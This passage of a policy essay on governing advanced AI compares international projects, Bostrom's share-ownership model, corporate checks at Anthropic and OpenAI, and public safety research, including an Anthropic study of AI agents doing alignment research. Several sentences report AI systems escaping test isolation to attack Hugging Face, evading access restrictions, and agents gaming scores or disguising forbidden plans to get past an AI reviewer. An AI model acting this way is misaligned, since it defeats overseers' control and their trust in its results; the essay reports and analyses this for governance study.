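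Having more members also means more people could leak secrets. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology spreading, and that this could be enough to rule it out. The wartime bomb project supports the worry, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos as a member of the British team. Dividing the weights among the founders would help protect stored copies. If a spy had a 30 per cent chance of stealing each founder's piece, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least six of the nine would be only about 2.5 per cent. Dividing the weights would not protect running copies. If nine data centres each held a readable copy and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of losing it, the chance of at least one theft would be 61 per cent. A project concerned about security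 would run its newest model at very few sites, but then most founders would have no running copy to switch off.

The plan gives 67 per cent of the shares to nine countries with less than a tenth of the world's people. India, which has more than a sixth, would get about 1 per cent unless it bought more. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, concedes that most of humanity would be under-represented and says this may be the best feasible arrangement if the United States has to take part.

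Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) offers a bolder defence, arguing that moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number represented by about a hundred million, while including everyone else multiplies it again by only about ten. But counting in multiples makes seven billion people look like a minor addition. The argument also assumes that a coalition represents its citizens, though in this one the American government could make every ordinary decision alone. A better argument is that several democratic governments are less likely than one to let the project become a tool of dictatorship, because each would fear the others.

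According to the same essay, so much might depend on the votes because the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, whatever its founders intended. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, that project could soon have a large enough advantage over every army and economy for this to happen. Forethought concludes that several governments, rather than shareholders, should control such a project, and that their agreement should expire. A critic could accept the danger but oppose a single project, because making it the only lawful developer removes the competitors who might otherwise have kept it in check. The reply is that if AI improved fast enough, one project would win anyway, so it would be better to choose that project's constitution in advance.

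That reply depends on a prediction that MacAskill has become less sure of. In a footnote, he says he is more hesitant about an international project than when he first wrote the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI's ability to improve its own software will have a fairly modest effect, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. He still tentatively favours the project, and is more confident that somebody should have a good design ready in case a crisis suddenly makes governments want one. But if progress is gradual, governments will have time to see whether regulation works before they create a monopoly that may be very hard to undo.

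## Can private firms be held to account without being taken over?

Regulation is easier to undo than an international monopoly, and it leaves the work with existing organisations. Supporters of private development usually begin with how much money firms can raise. In November 2026 Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public and another $26 billion to six companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The total is about three times what Juijn and colleagues wanted the EU to spend on a CERN for AI over three years, and no parliament had to approve the sales. Trading began 24 days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, whereas Intelsat's founders took two years to reach even interim agreements.

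Company law has also been tested far more than any charter for an AGI project. Investors and courts know what a share entitles its owner to, how shareholders remove directors, and who gets paid in a bankruptcy.

Private ownership also keeps power in more than one place. Bostrom describes this as a dual veto, since a risky step needs the agreement of both the company and the government, while in a state project it needs only the government's. Anthropic used its veto in February 2026, when it refused to lift its limits on military use, and officials used theirs when they restricted Fable 5. But the government can veto only what it knows about and has the power to stop, and that does not yet include training a model and using it internally.

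### Shares for everyone

Bostrom's open global investment model would build on this arrangement. He thinks the industry already roughly resembles the model, so his proposal is partly an argument against moving away from private ownership.

In the full version, an AGI company's shares trade publicly, and individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere can buy them, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000, and all of them earn profits. A group holding one class C share for every thousand class A shares held by others would have half the votes but only about a thousandth of the profits. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. This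 would give governments that want influence over the company a reason to accept the framework.

The host government could still tax the company, block unsafe products and halt development until it met safety standards. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up with very fast progress, so he suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

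Investors might not believe that promise once the company was enormously valuable, so Bostrom lists ways to make it harder to break. Congress could write it into law or a treaty. The company could put patents in foreign holding companies and keep some data centres and model weights abroad, where the US government could not seize them. Other countries could hold keys that American data centres need to keep running. If any six of nine countries were meant to be able to shut the data centres down, the data centres would need messages from at least four to continue.

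These protections would also obstruct a government with a good reason to intervene. If US regulators ordered the company to withdraw a dangerous model, a copy in another country would be out of their direct reach.

Bostrom does not say whether there should be one AGI company or several. The government could create a single company by licensing one developer, waiving competition law and letting it buy its rivals. That would end the domestic race but bring back the concentrated power that worried Davidson and Hadshar, this time held by private managers. Having several companies would be closer to the current situation, and competition would pass more of the gains to customers. Investors could buy shares in all of them in case one eventually won.

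He also hopes foreign shareholders would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, or to sabotage it, though he concedes that this would not make America's rivals give up their own projects today. Even a modest effect would require foreign shareholders to trust American law to protect their shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would have to expect the same treatment of its AI shares in a crisis over Taiwan, when it would most want the influence they gave it.

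### Is wide share ownership fairer than a national project?

Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so a project owned by the US government would exclude the other 95.8 per cent. Bostrom compares this with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under a curve showing the share of the total held by each fraction of the population, counting up from those who own least. If every American had an equal stake in the national project and nobody else had any, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of the world's people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* would be 0.021 and the coefficient would be 0.958,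 or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90–0.92 for world share ownership, which would make it slightly more equal than the national project.

He acknowledges that his estimate for shares is rough. He starts with a published figure of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated. But in the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares and only about 35 per cent of wealth, which suggests the adjustment should be larger.

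A formula shows how much the answer could change. If a fraction *f* of humanity owns shares, and the Gini coefficient among owners is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − *f*(1 − *g*).

| Fraction of humanity that owns shares | Gini for everyone if it is 0.7 among owners | Gini for everyone if it is 0.8 among owners |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
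| 10% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If inequality among shareholders is 0.8, Bostrom's lower figure for inequality in share ownership is right only if half of humanity owns shares, directly or through a pension. If only a fifth does, share ownership is as unequal as ownership of his national project. A project owned equally by the citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries, about 9 per cent of humanity, would score about 0.91 on Bostrom's measure, so the measure gives little reason to prefer shares to an alliance.

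The comparison also equates owning shares with having influence. Bostrom cites an estimate that three fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) cast about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He likens them to elected representatives, but people choose an index fund mostly for its low fees rather than for how its manager will vote.

The poorest people own no shares. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy some for them, though the governments of poor countries have the least money to spare. Taxes on the company would spread the gains further, but he accepts that most of the revenue would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

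His assumption about the national project is also generous. A president and a few officials might control it, and then most Americans would have no more say than foreigners. This possibility supports his model better than the Gini comparison does, because it concerns who makes the decisions.

### What critics said

One critic objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. The critic had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid encouraging another AI developer. Bostrom replied that the economy seldom ties rewards to such risks, and that society should hesitate to confiscate wealth from people who followed the rules of the time. He thought blame was more suitable, though governments could set a higher tax rate for gains above, for example, $1 trillion or 1 per cent of GDP.

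Those thresholds would not affect the people the critic had in mind. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million shares for each of Anthropic's seven founders, including some stock options. At the offering price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but they will choose who gets it.

Another commenter preferred to make companies liable for the harm they cause, citing a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. A company would pay (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ, where *H* is the harm, *M* and *F* are numbers set by law, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed. The signs include an AI acting independently, an AI working on a wide range of tasks, and negligent monitoring by its owner. With *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, an accident that did $90 million of damage and involved those three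 signs would cost the company $800 million. Small accidents would become expensive enough to make companies worry about large ones. The scheme wouldn't require any change of ownership, but a company would still have too little reason to avoid a disaster far larger than it could pay for.

Other critics said the model did nothing about misuse or AI that escapes human control. Bostrom answered that governments could add rules for both, though people who want a complete pause would need a different plan. The most serious objection to this answer was that the model is politically attractive because it suits the companies and their investors, and strict rules would make it less so. Bostrom replied that companies would object less to government investment than to nationalisation, closure or a state project that outcompeted them. That is probably true, but it does not show that they would accept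 strict rules. Nobody is seriously threatening them with a takeover now, so their alternative to strict rules is the light regulation they already have.

Bostrom intends the model for the period before superintelligence. After that, people might design something better with AI advice. One reader feared that by then the company would be rich enough to block any change. A dominant AGI company, like the United States in MacAskill's plan, might never have a reason to renegotiate.

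### Have the companies opened their ownership?

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 moved practice towards Bostrom's model by letting anyone with access to an American broker buy its shares directly, which only selected investors could do before. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for individual investors. The 980 million shares on sale were about 7 per cent of those outstanding, so individuals could get at most 1.5 per cent of the company this way. One foreign company, Taiwan's TSMC, joined the separate sale to businesses.

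SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), and Alphabet and Meta have been public for years. OpenAI, the main exception, has moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027 and cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, because investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)). Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would go public when it felt the time was right (Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

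Buyers of Anthropic's shares get much more of its profits than of its votes. The company has five classes of stock and is selling only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so if a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders' own class A shares amount to roughly a tenth of the company. If the three big fund managers eventually held a quarter of the class A votes, they would have about 12.5 per cent of the total.

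Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely spread, so Anthropic has met only half of his condition. The founders would say that a safety-minded company needs protection from scattered shareholders, who might demand faster releases. But the same protection leaves outsiders with little power to slow the founders down if they are the ones who want faster releases.

Going public makes a company easier to monitor. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts, and investors can sue it for misleading them. Its prospectus disclosed commitments to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, almost all of it computing. Nearly $70 billion of that is due within a year, or about $190 million a day, whether or not the company pauses training. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate roughly what it would cost the company to keep a promise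 to slow down.

### Checks inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explained the difference that being a public benefit corporation makes. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors had to accept, even if they thought he would run it badly. A public benefit corporation's directors could have taken that concern into account.

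The law lets directors put safety first but rarely requires it. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue if such a company neglected its mission, but they would have to own shares first, as would anyone harmed by a model who wanted to sue over that duty. Courts also generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), which will make it harder for investors to complain if it does so.

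The other public benefit corporations on the stock market are much smaller and include an eyewear company and an insurer, so there is no close precedent. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

Anthropic's stronger safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust can choose and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1 per cent does not count in those elections. The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it could appoint four directors who would. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The Trust has not publicly overruled management, either because they have agreed or because any disagreement has stayed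 private.

Anthropic's managers are not entirely separate from the people who oversee them. Because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The safety and risk committee consists of two outside directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

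OpenAI has a similar arrangement. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop a release. But when this structure took effect in October 2025, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

The one public test of such a power went badly. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. The employees had been about to sell shares at a high price, which gave them a financial reason to object. Anthropic's staff now own shares they can sell only gradually over the coming months, so they would also lose money if the Trust forced out Amodei and the price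 fell.

Public officials had more success with OpenAI. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. It gave up that part of the plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The non-profit kept control because these officials could go to court to defend it. They later obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

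### Will a company slow down by itself?

OpenAI paused or delayed its own work several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so these decisions are evidence that a private developer can stop without being ordered to.

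The first of these pauses came only after serious harm. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. A company can't decide to stop its systems if it doesn't know what they are doing. OpenAI also decided how long each pause would last and when its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders who disagreed could do little more than object.

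Anthropic's record also shows that a company can change its own promises. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But under the new condition, Anthropic need not pause when the leading developers are closely matched, which is when the race model predicts the most corner-cutting.

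On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe and under human control. He also said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This commitment is much firmer than the one in the February policy, but it is a chief executive's statement, and a successor could abandon it.

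In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explained why he wanted more than promises. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company could carry out the other two proposals alone, because a company cannot slow its competitors. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* reflects the same problem.

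This argument is largely correct when rivals are closely matched, though the companies have an interest in it because it excuses them for continuing. Competition law also makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down, because jointly delaying their products may make them look like a cartel even if their motive is safety. A government could remove that risk by ordering the delay or granting an exemption.

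### Who can make a company do what?

Embedded evaluators could learn things that outsiders usually miss, such as how a company uses a model before releasing it and whether a test environment is really isolated. But they work at the company's invitation, so unless a contract or law prevents it, the company can limit what they see, stop them from publishing it, or ask them to leave.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The government cannot enforce these promises directly. A company that broke these promises while still advertising them might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, and investors might sue a listed company, but courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances. Openly withdrawing would be legally safer than pretending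 to comply.

Illinois legally requires audits of frontier developers, so state officials can enforce the requirement when a company refuses. The main threat to the law is political. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a weaker national rule.

| Check | Who can use it | What they can require | Can they stop a training run? |
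|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit duty | Shareholders with enough stock | That directors consider the mission | Very unlikely |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors, supervised by two attorneys general | New company directors, or a halt to a release | Yes, through the directors they appoint |
| Anthropic's Trust | Its trustees | Four of the seven directors | Yes, through those directors |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within limits the company sets | Whatever access the company has agreed to | No |
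| White House accord | Nobody directly | Nothing beyond what companies choose to honour | No |
| Illinois audit law | State officials | An audit | Not through an audit alone |

Financial auditing is a useful precedent for the oversight that AI firms lack. American companies had outside auditors long before Enron collapsed in 2001, but Enron also paid its auditor for consulting, and the auditor approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors, limiting the other work they can sell to the companies they audit, and setting criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false reports, while leaving the companies in private ownership.

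AI audits would need similar rules but would be harder to carry out, because accountants have detailed standards to work to and there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model will stay under control. An auditor can already check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, who has access to the weights, and how quickly it reported an accident. If an audit found a dangerous model, someone outside the company would need the legal power to act, or the company itself would decide whether to keep training the model.

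## Should safety research be organised separately from training?

If a company paid to develop a reliable test of whether models stay under control, its competitors would benefit too. Suppose the test costs 1 unit to develop and would be worth 0.5 to each of four companies. Its total value would be 2, twice its cost, but a company that paid for it alone would lose 0.5, so no company pays for it alone.

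If all four companies split the cost, each would pay 0.25 and gain 0.25. Three of them could also split it and gain about 0.17 each, but the fourth would then gain 0.5 without paying, so each company has reason to wait for the others. A merged company would get the whole benefit, so it would pay for the test without any bargaining. A government could get the same result by taxing each company 0.25 and funding the work. This calculation also leaves out everyone who owns no AI company but would suffer in an accident, and counting them strengthens the case for public money.

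The argument does not cover all safety work. If the result also improved the company's own product by an amount worth another 0.6 to it, the company would gain 1.1 for a cost of 1 and would pay alone. This happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a safety technique that also makes models perform better. Customers reward some other safety work directly. For example, a bank will not let a model handle its email if a stranger can take over the model by hiding instructions in a message.

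Public money is therefore most useful for work that customers cannot see or that might lose the developer a sale, such as research on failures that will appear only in future models. A fund that paid for anything labelled "safety" would spend some of its money on product development that companies would do anyway.

Donors and governments already pay for some safety research. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, has directed $336 million to alignment research, according to *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group. Britain's AI Security Institute and its Canadian counterpart back a joint fund, the Alignment Project, along with companies and philanthropists. The fund offers researchers compute as well as grants, according to Greenberg. AlgorithmWatch complains that attention to superintelligence pushes aside questions such as democratic governance.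 Any funder has to choose which dangers to study, but voters have more say over a public funder's choices.

### What outsiders can study

Funding alone does not give researchers access to a frontier model. Ho and colleagues usefully distinguish people who need only an API from people who need the weights, but some work needs more than either. A model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, so a tester measuring what it can do needs a version without the refusals. Researchers who study how a bad tendency develops need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and enough chips to train them further in different ways.

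Developers supply some of this voluntarily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI says developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none.

A fix that works on a published model with two billion weights may fail on one many times larger, and an outside team cannot find out unless a company lets it test the fix on the larger model.

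### Company teams, public institutes and non-profits

A company's own safety team has the best access to its models. It can examine an unfinished model and ask colleagues to change the training. But the company's managers set the team's budget and can overrule it, and even with good access the team may miss problems. After its models caused security incidents during testing, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

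Britain's AISI is the better funded of the two government institutes. Part of the science ministry, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computers that cost over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before release and funds outside research. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

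CAISI received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million by counting part of a government technology loan, and thinks even a limited version of the centre needs $26 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, and that the president's science adviser agreed it could use more resources.

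The American centre has also had trouble with its independence. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that staff now answered informally to a White House office and the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The story relied on two unnamed former officials. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

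Neither institute can block a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, but had little influence on the decision. AISI has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with Britain's cyber-security agency, and AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. AISI also seems to find more weaknesses. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. The comparison is rough, since CAISI may report some findings only in secret.

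Non-profits can criticise governments as well as companies, but they usually have to negotiate for access. METR, a California group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations and received about $17 million in donations through one programme in 2024. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI gave the group access to the model's private reasoning. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

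LawZero avoids some of this bargaining by building its own systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it in Montreal in 2025, with about $30 million from donors, to develop an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue its own goals. LawZero needs less help from the companies than METR does, but $30 million would not pay for a frontier training run.

| Home for safety research | Access to frontier models | Independence | Published funding and staff | Power to act on findings |
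|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Full, including unfinished models | Managers control its budget | No comparable totals | Can change the model if managers agree |
| AISI (UK) | Before release, by agreement | Part of a ministry | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | Advice |
| CAISI (US) | Before release, often with safeguards reduced | Part of a ministry, with the White House closely involved | $10m a year, plus a loan | Advice |
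| METR | Whatever each company allows | No fees from companies, but confidentiality terms | About $17m from one programme in 2024 | Publication |
| LawZero | Its own and published models | Depends on donors | About $30m at its launch | Publication, or a safer design that others adopt |
| Joint international laboratory | Whatever members make their companies provide | No single government in charge | Only proposals so far | Depends on its founding agreement |

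A joint laboratory would be harder for one president to silence than CAISI was. But an American company would have to send its most valuable secrets to an institution with foreign staff, and only the US government could force it to. The European plans for shared laboratories do not solve this, because the leading developers are outside Europe.

Moving safety researchers into a separate institution makes them independent only if they also have the right to see the models and publish their findings. A law could grant both rights while letting companies keep their own safety teams. It could require developers to admit staff from a public institute and to answer serious findings in writing.

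### A Manhattan Project for safety

Some people want a much larger effort, which they often call a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that far fewer people worked on alignment than outsiders assumed. He estimated about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 researchers making AI more capable. He thought alignment was solvable if people took it seriously. Alignment research has grown since then, but so has spending on capabilities.

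There is a good case for a crash programme in safety research. If dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, ordinary grants are too slow. A government could fund several lines of research at once, as Leslie Groves did with ways of producing bomb material, and could order developers to provide models and chips. Safety methods are also easy to copy, so one success could protect every developer's systems. Rivals would have less reason to feel threatened by such a programme than by a national project to build AGI.

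The philosophers Friederich and Dung reject the comparison between AI alignment and the Manhattan Project in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). They think people who talk of "solving alignment" often assume that alignment is all-or-nothing, a single natural kind, mainly technical, realistically achievable, and clear enough to measure. Each of these assumptions may be false.

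It is harder to tell whether a model is safe than whether the first atomic bomb had worked. A model may be honest with most people but flatter a few, or behave well until it gets a new tool. Its makers also have to decide whose wishes it should follow when a user, an employer and the law disagree, and hiring more scientists would not settle that. Friederich and Dung worry that comparing safety research to the Manhattan Project encourages people to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. For example, a government that expected a solution by 2029 might let companies build systems that would be safe only if the solution arrived.

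*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes a similar point, comparing alignment to geopolitical stability or a happy marriage, which people have to maintain. One commenter replied that an automated system that could manage such things well would count as a solution. That is reasonable, but somebody would still have to find out whether the system could do it.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution, roughly, as building superintelligent agents, avoiding a takeover by them, and becoming able to get much of the benefit from them. This definition is clear enough to aim at, but nobody can confirm success before building the dangerous system.

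The best reply to Friederich and Dung is that a crash programme could work on problems with clear tests, such as protecting weights from thieves, detecting when a model is lying, or stopping it from obeying instructions hidden in a web page, without having to solve alignment as a whole. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, distinguishes failures that developers can easily detect and train away from those they cannot. He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. A large budget would help most with the easily detected failures, which worry him least. The money would still be worth spending, as long as nobody treated success on those failures as a reason to develop AI faster.

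### Can AI do the research?

A study from Anthropic gives some evidence about what a large, fast effort can do when success is measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small published models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards (jailbreaks)
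- following instructions hidden in material the model is processing (prompt injection)
- taking harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage (power seeking)
- stating things it knows to be false (deception)
- making claims that its source does not support (hallucination)
- letting a person's demographic group influence what it writes (social bias)
- revealing personal information (privacy violation)
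- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
- answering confidently when it does not know (concealing uncertainty)

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

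Chen and colleagues scored each method on a benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 closed half of the gap. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third gives a score of 40 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 57. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

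Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, for methods to correct seven of the failures, giving each researcher up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20 per cent. That comparison favours the agents because it sets their best methods against the average human proposal. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one.

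Even that comparison favoured the agents. They made roughly 150 attempts and kept the highest score, which was partly luck, while the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues accept this and read the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. However, the agents did not explore very widely. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, a variation on one published technique.

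In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap on a simulated audit in about 60 hours, while the version that Anthropic released had closed 72 per cent. The checkpoint had already had some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result does not mean that Sonnet could replace Anthropic's whole safety process. The experiment also shows the access problem, because only Anthropic could supply the checkpoint. Anyone with a suitable chip and a Claude subscription could repeat much of the first experiment, because the code is public.

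Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Other agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents did not try hard to hide their cheating, and a future model might.

The study provides little evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and their checks could have missed damage to other abilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that its models make good researchers, so a replication by AISI or a university would be valuable.

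### If chips become scarcer than researchers

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. If this holds for more of the field, the number of experiments will depend more on compute than on staff.

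The study's experiments used only about 75 chip-hours, for about 150 attempts of 30 minutes each on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took two days on 1,000 chips, 150 attempts would need 7.2 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $22 million, more than twice CAISI's annual budget.

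This would weaken one common objection to public safety research, that governments cannot match company salaries. A small staff with a lot of compute could do much more than it can now. But safety work would use capacity that the companies could sell or use to train the next model. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Governments could reserve public machines for safety work or require developers to set aside a fixed share of their own compute.

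An outside institute would also have to rent its automated researchers from the companies it was checking. If AISI used Claude to look for faults in Claude, a hidden fault in the model might also affect the search. The institute could compare results from several companies' models, though models trained in similar ways might miss the same things.

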